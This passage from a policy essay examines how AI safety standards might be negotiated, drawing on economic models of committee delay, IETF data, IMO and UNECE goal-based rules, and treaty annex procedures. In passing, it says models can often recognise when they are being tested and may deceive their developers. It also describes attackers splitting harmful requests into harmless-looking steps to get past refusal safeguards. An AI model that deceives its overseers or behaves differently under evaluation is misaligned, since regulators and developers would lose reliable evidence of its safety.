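In the example, each side loses an average of 6 by waiting for an even chance of gaining an extra 12, so on average it does no better than if it had yielded on the first day. If delay cost 2 a month instead of 1, the deadlock would last three months on average and each side would still lose 6. In this model, pressure that makes delay more costly therefore saves time without leaving either side worse off. By that logic, the EU may have slowed its standards committees when it postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, because companies no longer faced having to comply in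 August 2026 without standards.

This version is greatly simplified. It has only two sides, each knows what the other stands to gain, and neither can offer a compromise. It also includes only the members' own losses. Most people harmed by an AI system during the deadlock are not on the committee, so members have reason to hold out longer than the public would want.

### When waiting improves the standard

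The usual alternative to a committee is the market, where firms commit to their own designs and hope others follow. Farrell and Saloner (1988) modelled both in *Coordination through Committees and Markets*. In their model, the committee was slower but more likely to produce a common standard, and it did better overall even after allowing for the value of speed. A hybrid, in which firms negotiated but could also commit to a design on their own, did better still.

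AI already has something like this hybrid, since developers publish their own safety practices while committees negotiate. But the model concerns compatibility, where firms gain from matching one another, and that motive is weaker in AI safety.

Delay had no benefit of its own in Farrell and Saloner's model. When the two sides were evenly matched, tossing a coin on the first day would have given a better result than the committee. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe 2009, final version 2012) changed one assumption by having each side privately know how good its own proposal is. Everyone gains more from a better standard, but the side whose proposal is chosen gets a larger share of the gain.

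Each side gains more from winning if its own proposal is strong, and more from yielding if the other side's is. The side with the stronger proposal therefore has more to gain from holding out, and the side with the weaker one yields first. The deadlock ends with the better text adopted, even though neither side can verify the other's claims.

How long this selection takes depends on how much more the winner gets than the loser. Farrell and Simcoe measure this "vested interest" as v = (W − L)/L, where W and L are now the winner's and loser's shares of the gain. Without vested interest there is no delay, but a large vested interest causes long delays, which are longest when both proposals are good and the choice between them matters least.

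Farrell and Simcoe then add a neutral participant who cannot judge the proposals but can end the deadlock with a coin toss. Sides with weaker proposals yield first, so at any moment the sides still holding out have proposals of at least some quality *q*. If G(*q*) is the average quality of proposals at least as good as *q*, waiting longer is worthwhile as long as G(*q*) > (1 + v)*q*. If quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, G(*q*) is (1 + *q*)/2, and the neutral participant should step in when *q* reaches 1/(1 + 2v).

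| Winner's share compared with loser's | v | Quality at which to stop waiting | Chance that it comes to a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0.1 | 0.83 | 3% |
| 2 times | 1 | 0.33 | 44% |
| 5 times | 4 | 0.11 | 79% |

The committee should nearly always be left to finish if the winner gets only a little more than the loser, but somebody should usually end the argument early if the winner gets five times as much.

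A standards body is unlikely to decide by coin toss, but Farrell and Simcoe suggest that a government agency could be the neutral participant. The agency would have to decide by a fixed date and would accept an industry consensus reached before then. The European Commission has a similar power to adopt common specifications, but no deadline for using it.

The benefit to quality is also less certain in practice. In the model, a side holds out only because its proposal is good, but a real company may hold out because it is rich. Farrell and Simcoe note that small firms are often keener than large ones to have a standard, so a war of attrition may favour large firms' proposals.

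### Commercial conflict at the Internet Engineering Task Force

The best measurement of this kind of delay comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the standards that run the Internet. Its working groups debate drafts by email and at three meetings a year. A draft needs "rough consensus", which means support from well over half of the active participants, and the group's chair judges whether it has that support.

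The IETF began as a largely academic and government body. As the Internet became a business, the private sector's share of participants rose from about 50 per cent in 1993 to more than 80 per cent in 2001. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2010, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012) examines whether this slowed the IETF's work, using 2,601 drafts submitted to 249 working groups between 1993 and 2003. Simcoe measures commercial conflict by the "suit-to-beard ratio", the share of email domains on a group's mailing list that belong to .com or .net organisations.

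Groups that are more commercial might be slower only because they take on harder problems. To allow for this, Simcoe compared standards with the informational and experimental documents that the same groups publish through the same process. The IETF does not endorse those documents, so companies have little reason to fight over them. Standards took 774 days on average, and the other documents took 595.

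As the commercial share rose, standards took longer but the other documents did not. In the main estimate, each additional percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, and other estimates ranged from 4.2 to 12.3 days. The commercial share grew by about 30 points over the period, which implies a delay of about eight months.

The effect was largest for standards close to the applications people use, where the technology was changing fastest. Standards by academic and nonprofit authors took three to six months longer than those by commercial authors. Simcoe suggests that these authors have less to bargain with, since they usually work on only one or two standards and cannot trade a concession on one for support on another.

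This evidence comes from only one organisation, and email addresses are an indirect measure of conflict. Some of the eight months may also have been useful, because in Simcoe's model the proposals improve while the committee waits. Still, if AI's time horizon doubles every four months, it will quadruple during those extra eight months.

### Why AI is a hard case

Frontier AI resembles the parts of the IETF where conflict caused the longest delays, because the technology is changing quickly and the commercial stakes are high. The leading developers each release a model about every two months, so a requirement that held one company back for three months could put it behind its rivals. Farrell and Simcoe mention that other firms may once have let IBM set computing standards. Deferring to one firm avoids a deadlock because everyone else yields at once, but no AI developer has that standing today.

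Governments also disagree about what AI rules are for, as *Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes. The EU has strict rules for high-risk systems, while China requires filings and security assessments for systems that can influence public opinion or social order. The United States relies mostly on voluntary guidance, rules for particular sectors and state laws, and the Southeast Asian association ASEAN has issued non-binding guidance. The same system may therefore count as low-risk in one place and high-risk in another.

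These differences weaken the argument that delay selects the better text. Farrell and Simcoe's result requires both sides to value quality in the same way, as engineers might when they compare two data formats. If two governments disagree about whether the state should vet systems that influence public opinion, holding out longer shows only that a government cares more or loses less by waiting.

Another assumption in the models is that yielding is final. On AI committees it often isn't. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees reported that newcomers reopen points that others had nearly settled. If each settlement had a one in three chance of coming undone, the six-month deadlock in the earlier example would last nine months on average. A committee could refuse to reopen anything, but AI changes enough within one standards cycle that some newcomers will be right to reopen a point. Farrell and Simcoe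 quote a 2004 review of the IETF's problems, which found that the IETF had no good way to hear people with a genuine reason to revisit a decision while also dealing with those who block progress.

Some participants may not mind delay, because a company that would rather have no rule loses little while the committee argues and may even gain. The simplest model gives an implausible prediction for such a company. In that model, each side yields at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between yielding and holding out, so a company that came to lose only a quarter as much from delay as its opponent would become four times as likely as its opponent to yield first.

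Levin describes a more realistic version, in which each side has a small chance of being a type that gains from delay and never yields. Suppose this chance is 5 per cent for both a company and a safety group. Winning is worth 12 more than losing to each, and each month of delay reduces the safety group's payoff by 1 but the company's by only 0.25. The safety group then gives in at the start about 89 per cent of the time, because it expects the company to outlast it.

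A committee may agree quickly only because the members who want a strict rule expect to lose and never propose one. The record will then show a short, harmonious process.

### Agreement in a divided world

Several officials at the AI for Good summit in Geneva in July 2026 were pessimistic about global agreement. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Philippe Metzger, head of the IEC, as saying that the world is more fragmented and that it is "much more difficult to reach consensus". Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, called agreement among 193 member states "almost impossible". The ITU's Tomas Lamanauskas thought binding global frameworks were essentially out of reach in the current political climate.

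Lamanauskas had praised the speed of technical standards a year earlier, and the two positions are compatible. Voluntary standards require less of governments than treaties do. Bilel Jamoussi, a senior official in the ITU's standards bureau, argued in Geneva that such standards are the most practical way to begin cooperating on AI.

The United States prefers market-led development, according to Stokel-Walker, while China combines state investment with an active role in standards organisations. The state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology leads an effort to build a testing system based on ITU's benchmark standard, F.748.44. A government that regularly sends people to meetings can shape a text even if it never blocks one. But a standard with wide formal agreement may still not be widely used if the United States doesn't regard it as its own.

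The ITU conference in Doha four months later went better than these remarks might suggest, but its consensus on AI covered only general aims. According to CircleID, ITU's closing announcement also left questions about its role in Internet governance unresolved. Governments can still agree on a direction while leaving the most divisive points open.

Some governments may also want delay. In October 2025, for example, IMO members voted to postpone a decision on shipping emissions for a year.

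### The evidence for consensus

Supporters of consensus say that it produces better texts, wider compliance and fewer reversals. The claim about better texts is plausible, because committees compare proposals openly and people who dislike a draft have reason to look for its faults. In their research survey *Four Paths to Compatibility*, Farrell and Simcoe (2011) saw some reason to expect this process to produce better standards than a market race, but found little systematic evidence that it does.

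Simcoe found that IETF standards which took longer to approve later received more citations, while documents without endorsement showed no such pattern. The extra time may have improved the standards. But important standards probably attract both more argument and more citations, and Simcoe's data cannot separate the two explanations.

On compliance, the survey cites Rysman and Simcoe's study of patents that companies had disclosed to standards bodies. Citations to these patents increased after the bodies endorsed the technology, even though the endorsements were not binding. This suggests that endorsement encourages people to use a technology, but it does not show that endorsement by majority vote would have had less effect. The limited use of ISO/IEC 42001 shows that consensus alone is not enough to get a standard widely used.

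A milder standard can do more good than a strict one if more developers follow it. Suppose a strict standard cuts a risk by 80 per cent among developers who follow it, but only 40 per cent do, while a milder standard cuts the risk by 50 per cent and 90 per cent follow it. If all developers contribute equally to the risk, the strict standard reduces the total by 32 per cent and the milder one by 45 per cent. But if a single dangerous release is enough to cause a catastrophe, the few developers who ignore the standard matter most, and a high rate of compliance is less reassuring.

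The claim about reversals is the hardest to test, but recent American policy shows what supporters mean. A 2023 executive order from President Biden told the US standards agency NIST to write guidelines for safe and trustworthy AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025, *Aiming for AI Interoperability*). A change of government in one country could not cancel an ISO standard this way. The same protection also makes mistakes harder to correct, which is a larger drawback for AI than for technologies that change more slowly.

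### The lowest common denominator

Critics say that consensus reduces a standard to whatever the most reluctant member will accept. According to the Farrell and Simcoe survey, this can happen when committees escape a deadlock by leaving features optional, so that each company can keep its own design, or by agreeing on a framework that covers only the parts where compromise is possible.

Some AI documents fit this description. The ISO/IEC report on bias avoided the question of fairness, and the summary of ITU's benchmark standard leaves out risks to society. Neither case proves that the need for consensus caused the omission. The drafters may have left these subjects out because nobody had a reliable method, and a majority vote would not have fixed that.

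The theory is also inconclusive. In Simcoe's model, conflict makes members hold out for a better technology, so a slower standard can also be a better one. But Simcoe points out that this depends on what members give up to agree, and the benefit may be small if they combine everyone's conflicting demands in one design.

Sometimes the search for consensus produces nothing. Of the IETF drafts in the sample, 933 (36 per cent) expired without publication, after an average of 487 days. Some of these probably deserved to fail, but the figures do not show how many.

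A better test would compare the standards a body produced before and after it sped up. The IEC might be suitable, since its standards took 87 months on average in 1991, and by 1999 it was finishing a fifth of them in under three years. Farrell and Simcoe quote both figures from the IEC's annual reports, but neither their paper nor Simcoe's own compares the quality of the fast and slow standards.

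A partial standard can still be useful if it leaves the right decisions to each government. Wasi and colleagues propose a machine-readable label on which developers would report a model's bias, energy use and data sources in a common format, while each government would set its own limits. A regulator could then read a label from another country without accepting that country's limit on bias. Governments would still have to agree on what to measure, which is unsettled for bias in language models.

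## Goal-based standards

Committees argue mostly about details, and new AI models make those details obsolete. One remedy is to leave most of them out of the international text. A goal-based standard states the required result and lets those who must comply choose the means, so governments could in principle agree on it once and keep it while the technology changes. The IMO has regulated large ships this way since the 2010s, and in 2026 international bodies adopted goal-based rules for autonomous ships and self-driving cars.

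### The IMO's five tiers

In the 1990s the IMO's Maritime Safety Committee recognised that prescriptive rules could not accommodate new ship designs, according to IMO's *Goal-based standards*. A rule that fixes the thickness of a steel plate reflects the ships and steel its drafters knew. For oil tankers and bulk carriers of 150 metres or longer, the IMO therefore separated the required result from the means of achieving it, using five tiers.

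| Tier | Example | Who writes it | How fast it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals | Ships must be safe throughout their design life | IMO member governments | Very slowly |
| 2. Functional requirements | A design life of at least 25 years in North Atlantic conditions | IMO member governments | Slowly |
| 3. Verification | Auditors compare the detailed rules with tiers 1 and 2 | IMO sets the guidelines and appoints the auditors | Every few years |
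| 4. Detailed rules | Formulas for the thickness of hull plates | Classification societies or national authorities | Often yearly |
| 5. Industry practice | Welding procedures, staff training | Shipyards and suppliers | At any time |

Classification societies are private organisations that write technical rules for ships and inspect them, often on behalf of governments. Suppose a steelmaker develops a steel that rusts more slowly. Shipyards can change their welding procedures at once, and a classification society can revise its formula for the extra thickness a hull needs to allow for rust. IMO's auditors can check that hulls built to the new formula would still last 25 years. Governments don't need to renegotiate the 25-year requirement, because it hasn't changed.

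That requirement contains a fixed number, so a goal-based standard need not be vague. The number remains valid when shipyards change materials because it specifies how long a ship must serve. The compute threshold in the EU's AI Act is less durable because it depends on how a developer trained the model.

The committee agreed on the goals first. It approved the first two tiers in May 2006, subject to later adjustment, while it was still working on verification, according to Marine Link's *IMO Makes Progress on Goal Based Standards* (2006). It adopted the standards in May 2010, and they applied to ships ordered from July 2016. The committee confirmed that the rules of 12 classification societies conformed only about seven weeks before that date, according to Marine Link's *IMO Ushers New Era for Shipbuilding Rules* (2016). Ten years passed between broad agreement on the goals and the first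 orders that had to meet them.

The IMO wants its goals to be long-standing whatever the technology, but also specific enough that people do not interpret them differently. These aims conflict. "Ships must be safe" will never need amending, but two engineers could disagree about what it requires. The IMO addresses this through verification, which requires someone independent to check the detailed rules against the goals.

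### Autonomous ships

The IMO began work on autonomous ships in 2018, when three of its committees reviewed how existing treaties applied to such ships, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). The Maritime Safety Committee adopted a goal-based code in May 2026. It took effect on 1 July for cargo ships but is voluntary for now. According to the IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), governments will gather experience with the code before they start developing a mandatory version in 2028. They plan to adopt that version by July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032, about 14 years after the work began.

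The text of the code, in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), follows the same pattern as the tanker standards. The goal of its navigation chapter is safe navigation. One functional requirement is that people must be able to override an autonomous navigation system from any place where they can control the ship's navigation. The "expected performance" under that requirement is that the override should be simple to operate, independent of the system it controls, and immediate. None of this depends on how the software works, so it could apply equally well to navigation systems not yet invented.

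Other provisions are less definite. When a ship acts to avoid a collision, it should not create another situation that presents an "intolerable risk". The code defines this as a level of risk that is neither negligible nor tolerable, which gives little guidance. The applicant and the maritime authority of the ship's flag state have to agree on the evaluation criteria for each ship, with the aim of matching the safety expected of a conventional ship.

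The code also requires the affected part of the risk assessment to be repeated if the owner changes how the ship operates after approval, for example by giving its remote operators a second ship to control. A similar rule would be useful for AI. A developer that gave an existing model access to the internet or to a company's payment system would have to reopen its assessment, even though the model was unchanged.

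### Automated driving

The equivalent rules for cars come from a United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) forum on vehicle regulations, whose members include the United States, China and Japan. Canada's delegate traced the work back a decade, to about 2016, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), published on the draft by the US road safety agency NHTSA, describes five years of work on the regulations themselves. The forum adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

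UNECE administers two treaties, so there are two texts. Under the 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, each country is expected to start bringing the new Global Technical Regulation into its own law, but it may decline if it explains why. Under the 1958 agreement, countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) circulated this treaty's regulation on 30 July. It becomes final unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, so it cannot enter into force before late January 2027.

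The central requirement is that an automated driving system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). To meet it, the manufacturer must have a safety management system (procedures for finding and controlling risks) and submit a safety case, rather than hit a single performance figure.

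A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It consists of a claim, an argument and evidence. A manufacturer might claim, for example, that its car can avoid pedestrians at night within the area where it operates. The argument might be that the sensors detect people early enough for the car to stop at any speed it is allowed to reach. The evidence would be track tests, simulations and records of driving on real roads. An assessor can reject the case if the evidence is poor, or if good evidence does not support the claim, as when all the track tests took place in dry weather.

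Authorities can audit the management system, review the safety case and run their own tests to confirm it. Manufacturers must also report serious incidents after launch and periodically describe wider trends. These reports matter because a safety case is partly a prediction that experience on the road can prove wrong.

The details left out of the regulation are being written elsewhere. The delegates prepared 93 amendments to existing vehicle regulations to go with it. They are also writing guidance on how to interpret the requirements and what evidence to supply, and a new version was due in September, after the regulation's adoption, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). China led the drafting of the regulation's core contents and is now preparing mandatory national standards with more detailed technical requirements,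 according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). If other countries do the same, manufacturers could face detailed rules that differ between countries despite the shared goal.

### Whether goals save negotiating time

None of these goal-based rules came quickly.

| Rules | Starting point | Adopted | Applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tankers and bulk carriers | First two tiers approved, May 2006 | May 2010 | Ships ordered from July 2016 |
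| Autonomous ships | Review of treaties, 2018 | May 2026 | Voluntary from July 2026, mandatory from 2032 if on schedule |
| Automated driving | First discussions, about 2016 | June 2026 | Late January 2027 at the earliest, under the 1958 agreement |

Nobody knows how long the same governments would have taken to agree on prescriptive rules. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) points out that early predictions of widespread automated driving proved wrong, so part of the delay came from the technology itself. ICAO took more than 19 years to bring in its rules for remotely piloted aircraft, so eight or ten years may be fairly quick for a new kind of vehicle. The car manufacturers' delegate thought the UNECE group had reached its result quickly.

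There is a theoretical reason to expect goal-based standards to save some time. In a war of attrition, members give in sooner when getting their own design adopted is worth little more to them than accepting a rival's, and a text that favours neither design reduces that difference. ICAO's aircraft tracking standard fits this account, because it let airlines choose their own technology and took only nine months to adopt.

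Goal-based standards do little to help members who disagree about the goal itself. Two AI developers might readily accept a text that requires "adequate" safeguards without naming a technique, but governments that disagree about whether political speech by chatbots is a hazard would still disagree, and they would have fewer technical details to trade as concessions. Members may also save their arguments for the guidance document, in which case the overall negotiation would not necessarily be shorter.

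The case that goal-based standards last longer is stronger, at least for the tanker standards, because classification societies can change their formulas without reopening the goals. This is still a prediction for the two sets of rules adopted in 2026. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the international motoring federation (FIA) called the driving rules the beginning of an evolving framework.

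### One AI requirement in two forms

Suppose regulators want to stop AI models from helping unskilled people break into computer networks. They could write a fixed score into the standard, so that before release a model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the 1,000 harmful requests in a named test set. Or they could set a goal that a model must not give an unskilled person substantial help in breaking into computer systems, and require the developer to maintain a safety case to show that it doesn't.

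Suppose also that when the standard takes effect, most models refuse between 85 and 98 per cent of the requests, so the score separates better safeguards from worse ones. A year later, a new model refuses all 1,000, and soon its competitors do too. The benchmark is now saturated, meaning its scores no longer distinguish the models.

A perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. A model that complied with 0.3 per cent of such requests would still have about a 5 per cent chance of refusing 1,000 in a row, because 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the test can therefore rule out only failure rates above about 0.3 per cent. At that rate, an attacker making 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 95 per cent chance of getting help at least once. The developer may also have trained the model on the test requests. An attacker could also split the job into steps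 that each look harmless, which a set of single requests does not test.

Under the fixed-score version, every new model passes until the standards body agrees on an amendment. If that takes two years, a leading developer will release about a dozen models in the meantime, and the standard will be no use for assessing any of them.

Under the goal-based version, the text stays the same but the safety case has to change. The developer claimed that its model gives no substantial help, argued that the model refuses harmful requests, and offered the score as evidence. Once every model gets full marks, an assessor should ask for a harder test, such as a trial comparing novices with and without the model, or several weeks of attempts by professional hackers to get past the safeguards. The assessor could ask for this at the next release, two months later, without any international meeting.

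The text does not guarantee that the assessor will do so. An assessor who lacks time or expertise may keep accepting the old score, and then the goal protects people no better than the fixed number did. The failure may also be harder to notice, because anyone can see that a public benchmark is saturated, while a developer may keep much of its safety case confidential.

### Process standards

A process standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001, governs how an organisation manages risk and does not set a test score that models could max out. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum said at a February 2026 panel that such standards are fairly future-proof, but that evaluations will need updating as models advance (Digital Watch, *Setting the Rules*, 2026).

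The drawback is that an auditor certifies the organisation and may learn little about its models. Two developers might both have a procedure for testing dangerous capabilities, follow it and keep good records. One might find that its model is harmless, while the other finds that its model gives hackers some help, and its managers record and accept the risk. Both could keep their certificates, and a customer who saw only the certificates could not tell the two models apart.

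An organisation's management is also hard to judge from outside. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought that their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one in five businesses reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different questions and different people, so the gap is only suggestive. Trout and colleagues, who include several insurers, recommend prescriptive standards for AI agents, third-party audits and regular performance evaluations. This is some evidence that the people who would pay for an accident want to know about the product as well as the company.

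Process standards have an advantage over any single test because they also cover the next model. A developer that updates its software every few weeks needs a routine for deciding when an old safety claim no longer holds. The UNECE rules therefore require both the management system and a safety case for the driving system. An AI standard could do the same and require a certified developer to produce a new safety case for each frontier model.

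### Who decides what is safe enough

Goal-based drafting moves the decision about whether a particular system is good enough from the negotiators to whoever judges compliance. In its comments on the draft driving rules, the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) accepted the competent and careful driver as a general concept but considered it insufficient without objective criteria. It also warned that without independent evaluation, a safety case could become a paperwork exercise in which the manufacturer alone decides that its car is safe. This danger is greatest in countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator mostly acts afterwards.

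A few weeks before the forum adopted the rules, the UK proposed guidance under which each manufacturer would explain how it determines and applies the careful-driver level. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) describes two possible approaches, one based on a reference driver and the other on behaviour. One company might compare its system's reaction times with a simulated driver's, while another might list how a careful driver behaves at a junction. The authority would have to judge whether each company's benchmark is adequate, as well as whether its car meets it.

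It also matters whose judgement counts. Under the 1958 agreement, one authority's approval of a car can open the market in many other countries. When Switzerland's delegate asked whether the rules on authorities' competence would also apply to authorities that only receive approvals, the UK's delegate answered that they would apply only to authorities that grant them. The system saves a lot of repeated work but depends on every granting authority being competent. Under the IMO's more cautious code for autonomous ships, a ship's certificate lapses when the ship moves to another country's flag, and the new authority has to satisfy itself before issuing another.

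AI assessors would have a harder task than either group. Cars can be compared with human drivers' crash rates, and ships with the safety records of conventional ships, but a frontier model has no obvious conventional equivalent. Assessors could compare each model with its predecessor, but if each were allowed to be 10 per cent riskier than the last, a dozen releases could all pass while roughly tripling the risk (1.1¹² ≈ 3.1). A fixed comparison, such as what a novice can do with an ordinary search engine, would prevent this drift but require slow and expensive trials.

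The tests are immature as well. On the panel with Meserole, Rebecca Weiss, who runs the benchmarking organisation MLCommons, said that people keep asking what is "good enough" and that the answer needs a broad consensus. Evidence from actual use would help, especially as models can often recognise a test, but the number of problems has to be compared with the amount of use. Consumer Reports makes this point about cars, where crash counts mean little without the miles driven. For AI, the comparison requires data on how often people use a model and for what, most of which developers hold.

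### New Zealand's leaky buildings

Poor judgement under a goal-based code proved expensive in New Zealand. The country's Building Act of 1991 led to a national building code, in force from 1992, that stated the results buildings had to achieve. A wall, for instance, had to provide "adequate resistance" to moisture from outside. Either the local council or a private certifier could approve an owner's plans, and the two competed for business.

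During the following decade, many builders put up houses with smooth plaster-like cladding, narrow eaves and no drained gap behind the outer wall. From the mid-1990s they could also use untreated timber for the frame. Rain got in through small cracks and could not get out, and the frames rotted. An inquiry led by Don Hunn, a former head of the public service, reported on the failures in 2002, ten years after the code came in. In 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated for the government that about 42,000 homes were affected, with a possible range of 22,000 to 89,000. It put the cost at NZ$11.3 billion in 2008 prices, or about NZ$270,000 per home.

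The code was one of several causes. The timber frames rotted so fast partly because prescriptive standards had allowed untreated wood. Vancouver had a similar crisis with leaking apartment buildings in the 1980s and 1990s under a much more prescriptive code. In a 2003 article on the New Zealand case, the political scientist Peter May emphasized weak accountability, arguing that the code gave builders and certifiers more freedom without enough checks on how they used it.

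New Zealand's response fits that diagnosis. It kept the goals in its performance-based code and strengthened what the IMO would call the lower tiers. A new Building Act in 2004 introduced licences for builders and required the bodies that approve buildings to be accredited. The government also issued far more detailed guidance on cladding.

The legal scholar Cary Coglianese has done much of the research on when such rules succeed. In a 2003 article, Coglianese, Jennifer Nash and Todd Olmstead argued that performance-based regulation depends on the regulator's ability to specify, measure and monitor performance. New Zealand's regulators could specify that walls must stay dry, but they had no good way to tell at approval whether a wall would do so for years. AI regulators face a similar problem with hazards that appear only after release.

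Coglianese and David Lazer argued in another 2003 article that it can be better to regulate how firms manage their risks when regulators cannot easily measure results and the firms differ widely. This suggests treating AI hazards differently depending on how well they can be measured. Testers can already measure roughly how well a model finds security flaws in software, so a goal with a safety case could work there if the assessors are competent. Nobody can yet reliably measure whether a model would deceive its developers when it had a reason to. For that hazard, a standard can require developers to look for deception, report what they find and limit what the model can do in the meantime, but an assessor could not reliably certify that a model met a goal of honesty.

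## Technical annexes that change without every state's consent

Goal-based standards leave the details to assessors, who may lack the time or skill to judge them well. Governments that want the same test or number to apply everywhere can instead put the details in a technical annex to an agreement. They negotiate the agreement once, then update the annex through a smaller body or under a more lenient voting rule. Treaties on shipping, the ozone layer and chemical weapons have worked this way for decades, as have ICAO's rules on dangerous cargo.

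### When silence counts as consent

Under the 1960 version of SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, an amendment took effect only once two-thirds of the parties had formally accepted it. Governments adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances, according to IMO's *Conventions*. Accepting an amendment takes work by officials and sometimes a vote in parliament, so a government could hold up an amendment without objecting to it, by never completing the process.

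A new convention in 1974 incorporated the stalled amendments and made acceptance the default. An amendment to the technical chapters now takes effect on a set date unless more than a third of the parties object, or parties whose fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Suppose there are 150 parties, of which 60 accept an amendment, 10 object and 80 never reply. The amendment fails under the old rule, which requires 100 acceptances. Under the new rule, known as tacit acceptance, it passes because blocking it would take 51 objections, provided the 10 objectors have less than half of the tonnage.

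The tonnage test gives extra weight to countries with large fleets. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40 per cent of world tonnage. With one or two other large registries, they could block an amendment that every other country wanted.

SOLAS amendments now generally enter into force 18 to 24 months after adoption. The normal minimum is 18 months, with a year for objections and six months to prepare. In 1994 governments agreed on a faster procedure for exceptional circumstances, which halves the objection period and cuts the total to 12 months. Either way, the IMO must also circulate a proposal for six months before adopting it.

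Many amendments take longer because the IMO deliberately delays them. IMO's *Guidance on Entry into Force of Amendments to the 1974 SOLAS Convention* (2014) reinstated a four-year cycle, under which amendments normally enter into force together, on 1 January 2020, 2024, 2028 and so on. In June 2025, for example, governments adopted new rules on the equipment that pilots use to board ships. IMO's *Required Pilot Transfer Arrangements for Pilots and Other Personnel* (2025) gives their expected date of entry into force as 1 January 2028, two and a half years after adoption.

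An amendment that governments adopt less than 18 months before one of these dates has to wait for the next, so the longest wait is about five and a half years. The plan to adopt a mandatory code for autonomous ships by July 2030 leaves exactly 18 months before the January 2032 date. The guidance allows exceptions, such as after a serious accident that is likely to happen again on other ships. Governments presumably accept the wait for the same reason that many ICAO members ask for stability, since their regulators and shipowners would rather deal with one large change every four years than with frequent small ones.

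### Ozone, nerve agents and air cargo

Three other designs differ in how far a majority, or a small body, can bind everyone else. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and its parties can "adjust" the phase-out dates. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an annex of chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. ICAO's Technical Instructions set out how to pack, label and carry dangerous goods by air.

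| | Montreal Protocol adjustments | Chemical Weapons Convention annex | ICAO dangerous goods instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes | Any party, at least six months before the meeting | Any party | ICAO's panel of dangerous goods experts |
| Who decides | All parties, by consensus or, failing that, by two-thirds, with majorities among both developing and developed countries | A council of 41 states recommends, and the change passes if no party objects within 90 days; otherwise the annual conference decides | ICAO's Council of 36 states |
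| Who can opt out | Nobody, short of leaving the treaty | Nobody, but one objection sends the change to the conference | Any state, by filing a "variation" |
| Usual time | About a year | About a year if nobody objects | A new edition every two years, or weeks in an emergency |
| Example | Earlier end to HCFCs, proposed March 2007, in force May 2008 | Novichok nerve agents, proposed October 2018, in force June 2020 | Sodium-ion batteries, agreed by UN experts December 2022, applicable January 2025 |

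The Montreal Protocol goes furthest, because an adjustment binds even a country that voted against it. In September 2007 the parties brought forward the phase-out of HCFCs, a family of refrigerants, by ten years. In practice they have adopted adjustments by consensus, though the possibility of a vote may have made reluctant countries easier to persuade.

The power to adjust covers only chemicals that the protocol already controls. HFCs, another family of refrigerants, which warm the climate but do not deplete the ozone layer, were not on the list. Adding them took an ordinary amendment, which bound only the countries that ratified it. Governments first proposed one in 2009, the parties agreed on a text in 2016, and the United States ratified it in 2022.

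The chemical weapons procedure faced a much harder test. In March 2018 someone used a novichok, a type of nerve agent not listed in the annex, against a former Russian spy and his daughter in Salisbury, England. The United Kingdom blamed Russia, which denied it. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) describes what followed. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed an addition to the annex on 16 October 2018, and the convention's Executive Council backed it by consensus the following January. Russia dissociated itself from the consensus but did not block it.

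Russia then objected on 9 April 2019, a few days before the change would have passed automatically without an objection. The Council had voted down Russia's own proposed list of chemicals, and Burundi objected to that decision. Both proposals therefore went to the annual conference, which modified Russia's and adopted the two together by consensus in November. Both took effect on 7 June 2020, according to the organisation that carries out the convention (OPCW, 2020).

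Without the objections, the original proposal would have taken effect around October 2019, so the dispute added about eight months. That delay seems modest given that one party was accusing another of using the chemical in question. It helped that both sides could get something onto the list.

Starting the procedure took longer than completing it. The chemical lists had not changed since the convention came into force in 1997, although descriptions of novichoks had been in print for years. The convention's scientific advisers considered them in 2011 but had no information they could verify. The new list soon proved incomplete, because in August 2020, two months after it took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related nerve agent that was not on it.

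The convention prohibited that attack anyway, because its main text bans using any toxic chemical as a weapon. The annex only determines what states must declare and what inspectors routinely check. Kelle suggests that the parties reaffirm and clarify the general ban, since no list of specific molecules will cover everything a chemist could make.

ICAO's dangerous goods instructions are the most routine of the three. They largely follow model rules that a United Nations committee writes for all forms of transport. Rules for sodium-ion batteries, a newer alternative to lithium ones, took about two years to get from the UN committee into ICAO's text, no faster than an ordinary ICAO amendment. But airlines and shippers know when each edition is coming, and ICAO can act between editions, as it did with lithium-ion batteries in 2016.

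### The IMO's net-zero framework

All these procedures depend on governments accepting that the matter in the annex is technical. Some governments did not accept this when the IMO tried to put a price on greenhouse gas emissions from shipping.

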